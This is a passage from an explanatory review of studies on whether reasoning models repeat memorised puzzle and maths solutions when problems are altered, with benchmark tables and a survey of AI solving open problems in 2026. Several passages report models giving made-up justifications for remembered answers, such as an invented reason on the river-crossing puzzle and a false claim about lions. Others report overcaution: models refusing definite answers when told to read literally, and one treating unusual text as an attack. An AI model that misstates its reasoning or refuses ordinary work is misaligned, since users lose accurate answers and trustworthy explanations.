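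Detecting a change to a puzzle may not be enough to prevent the error. On an altered river-crossing puzzle, one model seemed to detect that the problem was different but generated a made-up reason for repeating the original solution.

### How much the familiar wording matters

Malek and colleagues used their 64 reworded controls, such as the football version of the chameleon puzzle, to measure how much of the failure came from the altered puzzles' resemblance to the originals.

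| Model | Type | Originals | Variants | Controls | Familiarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning | 73% | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 80% | 67% | 73% | 6 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 77% | 50% | 59% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 72% | 55% | 66% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 66% | 36% | 48% | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Other | 67% | 55% | 63% | 8 |
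| Gemma 3 27B | Other | 52% | 41% | 50% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Other | 67% | 53% | 70% | 17 |
| GPT-4o | Other | 58% | 33% | 52% | 19 |

All nine models were more accurate on the controls than on the variants, by an average of about 9 percentage points for the reasoning models and 13 for the others. The reasoning models were on average 11 points more accurate than the others on the variants, but they were also 6 points more accurate on the controls. More than half of their advantage on the variants therefore seems to come from being better at such problems in any wording, and only about 5 points from relying less on the familiar text. Those 5 points amount to about three puzzles out of 64, so they are weak evidence that reasoning reduces errors from memorised patterns.

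Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is an exception to the general advantage of reasoning models, solving only 36% of the variants compared with 53% for the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. But it also scored 22 points lower on the controls, and it did worse on most of the word-counting tasks that Malek and colleagues generated. Its low score on the variants therefore seems to reflect a general weakness on simple problems rather than a stronger tendency to recall the original puzzles.

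The way the researchers made the controls probably exaggerates the penalties. They had o1 or a Gemini Flash model draft each control and then solve it. If the model failed, they had it try again. They therefore kept controls that a model got right, whereas they had kept variants that models got wrong. This selection would make the controls look easier even if memory had no effect. It may also explain part of Gemini 2.0 Flash's high score on them.

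Another flaw could make the penalty too small rather than too large. A model may recognise the chameleon puzzle behind the football clubs and recall the original solution there too. This could be one reason why GPT-4o failed almost half of the controls, even though their answers were meant to be obvious.

### Tests in which thinking did not help

A Chinese-language test from a few months earlier gave much worse results for reasoning models. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, had 17 people collect simple puzzles and school problems, then change a key condition in each. Each variant had to require a different approach, so changing a number was not enough. In one original, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other, and the question is when they meet. In the variant they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The set has 158 pairs of text problems and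 57 pairs of problems with images.

The table shows average accuracy on the text problems over five attempts. For the last column, a sentence before each problem told the model that the question was correct and that it should follow the literal wording.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Variants with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
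| GPT-4.5 (no long reasoning) | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking version | 81.9% | 23.8% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ordinary version | 73.7% | 21.4% | 27.5% |

R1's accuracy fell by 64 points when the puzzles were altered, and o1's fell by 56. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the cleanest comparison because the same model ran with thinking on and off. Thinking raised its accuracy on the originals by about 3 points and lowered it on the variants by about 2, so the gap between the two grew. The instruction to read literally also helped Claude less with thinking on (4 points) than off (9 points). The two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash show a similar pattern, although Google offered the thinking version as a separate experimental model.

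These results may differ from Malek and colleagues' because of the answers the variants require. Thirty-two of the text problems have no solution, and some models, including R1, recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable cases. A model trained mainly on problems with definite answers might learn to always give one. That general habit would also be a memorised-pattern error, but it cannot explain most of R1's failures. R1 solved the equivalent of about 36 variants, so even if it missed all 32 unsolvable ones, it solved at most 28% of the other 126.

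Yan and colleagues also chose originals that strong models could already solve, which makes the gaps between originals and variants larger. This does not affect the comparison of results on the variants with thinking on and off. But an ordinary GPT-4o model graded every answer and may have misjudged some of the unusual ones.

Reasoning models looked better in a test published six months later. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, and people graded the answers from six commercial models. The best models were close to perfect on the originals. On the variants, the study pairs a "thinking" model with a "non-thinking" one from each company, but the two are different models:

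| Company | "Thinking" model | "Non-thinking" model | Solved only by the first | Solved only by the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, 59.7% | GPT-4o, 29.5% | 48 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.3% | 33 | 18 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4, 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46.3% | 37 | 25 |

o3 solved nearly everything that GPT-4o solved, and 48 variants more. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, failed 25 variants that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet got right, and the difference between their totals is small enough to be chance. If reasoning simply removed memorised-pattern errors, the second model in each pair should rarely have succeeded where the first failed. That was true only for OpenAI's models.

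### Is the model correcting a typing error?

Some wrong answers may be reasonable, if the model took the edit for a typing error and answered the original puzzle to be helpful. One puzzle used by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues seems to support this objection. In the original, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each randomly chooses a direction and walks along the edge. The ants avoid a collision in only two of the eight equally likely combinations of directions, all clockwise and all anticlockwise, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so none of them collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One stated that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That reading is reasonable because "randomly" makes little sense with only one choice, and stating it lets the user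 correct the model.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the broader objection that questions that look like riddles nearly always need a trick, so it may be rational to look for one. The wording of the questions adds to this impression. For example, "How is this possible?" implies that the cowboy's departure on Monday needs explaining. The researchers reply that a model relying on this pattern is still not checking whether the particular question needs a trick. That seems right for a user who wants an answer to the question as written, though it does not make the model's guess irrational.

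Models may fail some variants because they take the change for a typing error and answer the original puzzle instead. The reworded controls give no reason to suspect such an error, so comparing failure rates limits how much this can explain. o1 failed 50% of the variants and 41% of the controls, so at most about 9 of those 50 percentage points could come from "correcting" the question. For GPT-4o, the limit is about 19 of 67 points. These limits assume that the variants and controls are equally hard, but the bias in how Malek and colleagues selected the items should make the limits too high rather than too low.

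Yan and colleagues' instruction tests the objection more directly because it guarantees that the problem contains no mistake. It raised o1's accuracy on the variants by 11 points, but R1's by only 4. Averaged across all the models, it narrowed the gap in accuracy between the originals and the variants from 52 points to 47. Some of that improvement may come from more careful reading, so the tendency to mistake the alterations for typing errors probably explains less than 5 points of the gap.

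The instruction also reduced Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original puzzles from 82% to 44%. Models often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned what "fair" meant and refused to give a definite answer.

Fascendini and colleagues found that people solved 80.5% of the altered riddles but only 50.5% of the originals. These results are less useful for comparison with models than they seem, because the researchers excluded responses from people who already knew the riddle. Most of the remaining participants therefore had no memorised answer to resist, whereas the models often had one.

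### Types of error and better prompts

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to locate the point at which a chain of thought goes wrong. They divided each step into a premise and a conclusion and judged the two separately:

| Type of step | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound step | Right | Right |
| Deductive failure | Right | Wrong |
| Compounded failure | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fortuitous correctness | Wrong | Right |
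| Declarative statement | Restates a clue or earlier finding | None |

They applied this scheme to 50 chains from five small open models, using GPT-4o to label the steps. About half of the steps were sound, and 25% to 35% were deductive or compounded failures. The most common fault in the premises was insufficient evidence, followed by assumptions the puzzle did not support. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels only 71% of the time.

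The scheme identifies faulty logic but not its source. An unsupported assumption might come from memory of the original puzzle or be an ordinary mistake. Sometimes the source is fairly obvious. In a famous riddle, a prisoner must choose between a room of fire, a room of killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The answer is the lions, because they must have starved to death. When the researchers changed three years to three days, a model still chose the lions, with the explanation that they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. Lions can easily go three days without food, so the model seems to have reproduced the remembered answer and added a false claim to support it.

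Some of the expected answers are questionable too. In one variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using a bridge or getting its fur wet. The accepted answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open questions to allow fewer answers, and this one became a choice between a bald dog and a frozen river. A frozen river would explain how the dog got across, which baldness doesn't, but it wouldn't explain how the dog stayed dry in the rain.

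They also wrote a longer prompt to prevent such errors. It told the model to read the problem twice, work through it step by step, and check the answer against the original question. It banned memorised solutions, unstated assumptions and "standard" interpretations. If information was missing, the model was to say so instead of guessing.

| Model | Variants, usual prompt | Variants, longer prompt |
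|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 10.1 points, and the paper reports about 10% for the commercial models. Even with the longer prompt, the best of the small models failed 44% of the variants. The true benefit may be smaller, because the researchers revised the prompt after seeing how models failed on benchmark problems. They also changed many things at once, so the results do not show whether the ban on memorised solutions helped or whether the extra checking produced the entire gain.

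### Newer models

Models released in 2026 still made errors from memorised answers when they responded without much reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues asked nine models to give one definitive answer to each riddle, with a one-sentence explanation. On average, the models solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, whereas people did better on the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if the riddle still contained a trick.

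Stronger models were not always better at solving the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the originals but only 35% of the altered versions, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 75% of the originals and 57% of the altered versions. Opus had also memorised far more of the riddles word for word, which is consistent with the link between memorising a riddle and failing its altered version.

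Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main exception, solving 96% of the originals and 86% of the variants. It looked for a trick in only about 3% of the variants, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. Fascendini and colleagues state that no response came from a model with thinking turned on, but they explicitly disabled thinking only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings. Google's documentation lists no "off" setting for thinking in the Gemini 3 series, so Gemini 3.1 Pro probably did reason before it answered. That might explain its success, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Malek and colleagues class as a thinking model, also ran at its default settings and solved only 47% of the variants. The study therefore provides a baseline for answers without extended reasoning, except perhaps for the two Gemini Pro models, and it can't show how thinking affected their scores.

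Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, compared thinking on and off using probability problems. They tested models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, with thinking at medium effort and without thinking. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers. Thinking made little difference on the textbook exercises but clearly helped on the counterintuitive problems, except for Mistral Large 3. GPT-5.4 with thinking did best on the counterintuitive problems, at 84%. Some of the comparisons may be between different models, since the paper lists both Qwen 3.5 Plus and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

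One of the problems alters the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, which is the prize the contestant wants. The host can't tell the two sheep apart and opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, picking at random if there are two. The contestant sees that this sheep is the ordinary one.

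The best choice now depends on how likely the host was to reveal the ordinary sheep in each case. If the contestant has chosen the golden sheep, the host must reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant has chosen the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time. If the contestant has chosen the ordinary sheep, the host cannot reveal it. Each first choice has a probability of 1/3, so

$$P(\text{chose golden}\mid\text{ordinary shown})=\frac{\tfrac13\times 1}{\tfrac13\times 1+\tfrac13\times\tfrac12+\tfrac13\times 0}=\frac23$$

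The contestant should therefore stay with the first door. Several models recommended switching, which is the right answer to the original.

Avena and colleagues also disguised well-known paradoxes in new stories while keeping the same logic. Accuracy fell by over 20% on average, mostly in models without thinking. The original solution still works on a disguised paradox, so this fall measures how much the models had relied on recognising the problem, not how often recognition misled them. Some stronger models recognised the original anyway, which supports the suspicion that Malek and colleagues' controls also reminded models of the famous puzzles.

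Thinking did not clearly protect models when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. The most harmful suggestions included an argument written by another model and lowered accuracy by 34% on average. A remembered solution written out in a chain of thought might mislead a model similarly, though the researchers did not test this.

These studies only cover models up to the first half of 2026, and there seem to be no similar results for the newest models on altered puzzles. *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026) tests newer models on human-written puzzles but does not alter them. The best model, GPT-6.1, solved 74.8% of a shared set of 255 puzzles, and 17 were not solved by any of the nine models.

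## How do reasoning models fare on unfamiliar multi-step mathematics and logic?

Mathematics and logic problems take many steps that depend on one another, so a chain of thought should help more with them than with altered riddles. But a model can also score well on mathematics from memory, because many problems are online with their solutions.

### Word problems with added clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* contains versions of its school maths problems with different numbers, as well as harder versions. One problem is to find the cost of a 60-minute phone call at 60 cents a minute, dropping to 50 cents after ten minutes. The hardest version adds a second price drop after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over ten dollars.

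Another version adds an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Type | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
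|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | Other | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Other | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Other | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |

The paper suggests that accuracy falls on longer questions because models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. That could explain why Gemma 2's accuracy fell by 37 points when the questions gained two clauses. The explanation fits o1-preview poorly, because that model solved the longest questions about as well as the shorter ones.

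The irrelevant remark is a better test of habit. School problems rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model can learn to use every number it finds. With the remark, o1-preview scored 15 points lower than on the renumbered questions, o1-mini 29 points lower and GPT-4o 32 points lower. Reasoning training therefore did not remove the habit, and o1-mini's drop was almost as large as GPT-4o's.

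Some of these questions are debatable, since a person might mention the small kiwis precisely because they shouldn't count. One of the clearer questions gives the current prices of some school supplies, along with a remark that prices were 10% lower last year, and the task is to find what the supplies cost now. The answer is 291 dollars, but o1-preview applied the reduction and answered 261.90. Some models did no better after being shown eight worked solutions to the same question without the remark, although a few weaker ones improved considerably.

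Later results from small models support the same conclusion. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) describes a test that added irrelevant details to Bangla word problems. Ordinary models lost up to 41 points, while reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and used five times as many tokens.

### Edits that break the usual method

A model could pass the renumbered questions by memorising a method for each type of problem. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore edited 279 competition problems in two ways for *MATH-Perturb*. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits, all of which change the answer. The simple edit leaves the original method usable, while the hard edit changes a few words so that the method no longer works. The models were not allowed to run code, because a short program could have solved many of the problems by trying every possibility.

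In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit together, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It solved the variant in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

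| Model | Type | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits | Gap, originals to hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.8 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 14.3 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Other | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 21.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Other | 77.8% | 77.4% | 56.6% | 21.2 |
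| GPT-4o | Other | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Other | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 25.8 |

The three reasoning models scored almost as well on the simple edits as on the original problems, and the hard edits lowered their scores less than those of the other models. However, the hard edits were meant to require more advanced mathematics, so even a model with no memory of the originals would do worse on them. There were no reworded controls to measure how much of the drop came from familiarity with the originals.

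Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. However, o1-mini failed only 60 hard variants while Claude failed 171, so its higher share doesn't mean it made more of these errors. The estimates cover only failures on problems that the model could solve in an easier version, which implies roughly 18 to 24 memorised-pattern errors for o1-mini and 18 to 43 for Claude. These ranges overlap, so the study can't show that the reasoning model made fewer of them.

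There seem to be no published results on the hard edits for the strongest models of 2026. Those models can already solve most problems like the unedited originals. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) ranked Gemini 3 Pro first in January 2026, with a score of 96.4%, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on it because scores are so high.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests some newer models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rewritten in 13 ways that include scrambled syntax and visual encodings of the text. Most commercial models held up well, but Claude Opus 4.6's average accuracy fell by 52%, which the paper attributes to safety training that makes the model treat strange-looking text as an attack. The average accuracy of Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, fell by 47%. All the models coped fairly well when only the wording changed, so their failures seem to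 come more from trouble with unusual text than from recalled solutions.

### Knights and knaves

Newly generated logic puzzles have no published solutions for a model to memorise. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Ben would be a knight, but a knight could not falsely say that both were knights. Ann is therefore the knight and Ben the knave. If Ben instead says "Exactly one of us is a knight", the same reasoning shows that Ann is the knave and Ben the knight.

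Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, wrote a program that generates such puzzles and makes small changes like this one. They measured memorisation with a score:

$$\text{memorisation score}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{consistency})$$

Consistency is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 45 of those 90 after the change, has a consistency of 0.5 and scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. A moderate score does not prove memorisation, because a model that remembered nothing but failed at random on 30% of puzzles would score 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.21. Comparing puzzles that the model has trained on with new ones is more informative.

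Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. The scores were generally higher on the training puzzles than on new ones, and reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight characters. Yet the models also learned to reason as they memorised. They got better at new puzzles, including ones with more or fewer characters than those in training. As training continued, Llama memorised more puzzles but also became more consistent on the ones it solved.

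The models failed almost completely on puzzles in which knights always lie. They had evidently learned to treat knights as truthful whatever the puzzle's rules, which is a clear memorised-pattern error. These tests did not include a reasoning model, so they don't show whether long reasoning would correct it.

The study found that, on puzzles the models had not been trained on, o1 solved 86% of those with eight characters and 67% of those with eighteen. The best of the other models solved at most 70% of puzzles with two characters and 11% of those with eight, and asking these models to reason step by step did not help much on the difficult puzzles. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> possible puzzles with eight characters, so o1 can hardly have memorised the answers.

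### Problems that are longer but no harder

o1's accuracy still fell as the puzzles grew. Malek and colleagues, whose altered puzzles tested recall, also generated tasks that become more tedious without becoming harder in principle. In one, the model sees a logical formula such as "(P or not Q) and R" and four ways of making its letters true or false. It has to find the one that makes the whole formula true, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The table gives accuracy on formulas with up to eight different letters as the nesting of brackets deepens.

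| Levels of nesting | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 68% |
| 8 | 80% | 78% | 28% | 45% |
| 12 | 43% | 38% | 38% | 35% |

The two reasoning models did far better at eight levels, but by twelve levels their advantage had nearly disappeared. Other tasks showed a similar decline. One task was to plan a trip within a budget on a map of 20 cities. Given five attempts per problem, o1 found at least one valid route for every problem that required visiting five cities and for 75% of those that required eight, while R1 fell from 55% to 5%. o1 could count how often each of several words appeared in a short paragraph, but its accuracy dropped below 40% with three or more words in much longer texts. Each setting had only 20 problems, so small differences between models mean little.

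Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, drew a stronger conclusion from four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves |
| Checker jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves |
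| River crossing | Take *n* actors and their agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is present | Depends on the boat |
| Blocks world | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

Shojaee and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, thinking gave a clear advantage. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero with or without thinking, although thinking delayed the collapse. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The researchers conclude that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

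Besides the earlier objections about unsolvable puzzles and token limits, critics said that the models could not use tools. One of the replies began as a joke, but Malek and colleagues accept that some of these concerns are legitimate.

The unsolvable puzzles are river crossings with six or more pairs of people, who cannot all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. Failing to solve them shows nothing about a model's reasoning, but the other three puzzles do not have this problem.

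Output limits matter for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, enough for about 6,400 moves if each move takes about ten tokens, and thirteen discs need 8,191 moves. But the solutions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning chains were already almost always wrong with eight discs, which need only 255 moves. The limit is even less likely to explain failures in checker jumping, where ten checkers of each colour need 120 moves.

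The objection about tools is the most important for interpreting the results. To move a tower of any height, one moves everything above the largest disc to the spare peg, then the largest disc, then the rest on top of it. A program of a few lines can apply this rule and print every move. A model that can write such a program has a general solution, even if it makes mistakes when it lists hundreds of moves itself. The results still support a narrower finding, that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in text and did not benefit when the prompt gave them the algorithm.

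### Why a failure on a long task need not be recall

These failures may not be memorised-pattern errors. A wrong 200th move in the Tower of Hanoi usually isn't the right answer to a better-known puzzle, and a small chance of error at each step is enough to explain it. The Tower of Hanoi is also one of the most famous puzzles in computing, so memory should help a model solve it.

To show that recall causes such errors, researchers would have to compare equally long tasks that differ in familiarity. One of Malek and colleagues' tasks comes close to this comparison. The model had to find the negation of a logical formula in which the names were either single letters, as in most textbooks, or random strings of 20 characters. On the most deeply nested formulas, the random strings lowered o1's accuracy from 75% to 62% and R1's from 82% to 68%. Unfamiliarity may be part of the reason, but long strings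 are also harder to copy correctly. Some models abbreviated them to single letters and made mistakes as a result.

Length does not explain every failure on unfamiliar logic either. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (May 2026) used a set of proof problems and found that the best models could mostly combine many steps of ordinary deduction. They had more trouble with problems where every choice restricts many others, such as colouring a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The paper reports that these problems were not simply larger and did not simply need longer proofs.

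### When training retrieves memorised answers

Memorised benchmarks can also make reinforcement learning appear to improve reasoning when it does not. In 2025, researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when they rewarded its answers at random. The same training barely improved Llama 3.1 8B. Either Qwen was so good at mathematics that any training brought out its ability, or it had already memorised the answers.

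In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation by showing the models only part of each problem. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, asking when 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. The table shows results for prompts containing the first 60% of each problem.

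| Model | Problem set | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench's problems came out after Qwen2.5, so the model could not have trained on them. Its ability to complete the older problems is therefore strong evidence that they were in its training data. Given the same share of each AIME problem's text, it reproduced the rest for 20% of the 2024 problems but none of the 2025 problems. This fits Shojaee and colleagues' observation that models did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, although people did better.

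Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems with one to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five or ten steps, rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance until it beat the best of its 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards didn't reliably improve its performance, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it.

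Random rewards can help a model retrieve an answer because of how the training algorithm limits change. It compares each token's new probability with its old one:

$$r=\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{old}}},\qquad 0.8\le r\le 1.2$$

On average, random rewards push a token's probability up if it falls below 0.8 times its old value and down if it rises above 1.2 times that value. For a token with an old probability of 0.5, these limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Training therefore favours tokens that were already very likely, and on MATH-500 those tend to belong to memorised answers. Another part of the apparent gain came from formatting. The untrained model scored much lower with the standard chat format, and training mostly brought it back to its score without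 that format.

The comparison is imperfect because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Their answers are long decimals, so Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for close answers, and random rewards might work differently on such problems. But the partial prompts show directly that the model had memorised much of MATH-500, and the gains from correct rewards show that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to calculate better. A higher score on an old public benchmark could therefore come from either memorisation or better calculation.

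### Open problems solved in 2026

The strongest evidence that AI systems can go beyond recall comes from problems whose answers nobody had published. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but these puzzles had known answers. In 2026, AI began to solve open research problems in large numbers.

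In September, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The model took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI published the model's solutions to 372 other long-standing problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and each solution used about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. Most of the attempts used a single prompt, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI supplied computer-checkable proofs for 127 of the problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson credits the papers with "clever new ideas".

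Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that a mathematician has suggested the Navier–Stokes solution may have drawn on his unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies this. Even if he were right, his work would not explain the solutions to the hundreds of other problems.

The second case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge explains that the proof derives from Stepanov's older argument for a related problem. That argument relies on a property called multiplicity, which is hard to find in the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and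 he guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then got much further than he had and worked out how long a chain of certain constructions had to be to replace multiplicity.

The proof contains 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* quotes the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Claude clearly used existing mathematics, as any mathematician would, but it could not have recalled a proof that did not yet exist.

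According to Scientific American, AI tools helped get about 100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős marked as solved, but mostly by finding solutions that were already in the literature. AI has also produced new results. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

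In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) estimates that AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. That is fewer than OpenAI's figure of 372, but still a large change from a few years earlier, when people mocked leading models because they could not consistently multiply numbers. The results include proofs, not only counterexamples to conjectures.

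Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results like these as an "existence proof" that AI can make important contributions to research mathematics. They also prove that AI systems can reason through many new steps to a conclusion that was not in their training data, but they do not show how often the same systems give a familiar answer to an altered question. An open problem has no published solution for a model to repeat, and no small edit for it to overlook. Failed attempts also do little harm. OpenAI's model left roughly nine in ten of its problems unsolved, and a proof checker can reject a faulty argument, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an altered riddle usually gets one unchecked answer.

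A model's learned habits may matter even in this work. OpenAI prompted the model to give a full solution even if the problem was "open", perhaps because a model would otherwise tend to reply that nobody had solved it.

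## Does the same model do better with its thinking switched on?

Most of the comparisons so far are between different models. When the same model runs with thinking on and off, any difference in its memorised-pattern errors can't be due to a larger network or newer training data.

### What the switch changes

When thinking is switched off in models such as Qwen3, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt contains an empty reasoning block, so the model goes straight to the answer (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*).

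The comparison is still flawed because developers may train the two modes on different examples. If so, the modes differ in their learned habits as well as in how much they write. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) mention this problem along with differences in prompt format and response length. They treat thinking as a setting users can choose, not as a controlled test of the reasoning chain itself.

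A model may also keep reasoning in direct mode. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that a hybrid model, which has both modes, wrote longer responses with thinking off than an ordinary model did, and still used some of the words typical of reflection. Studies that compare the two modes therefore probably underestimate the effect of thinking. In their strictest setting, Lei and colleagues avoid the problem by starting the model's response with "The answer is" and letting it finish the sentence, but most studies don't do this.

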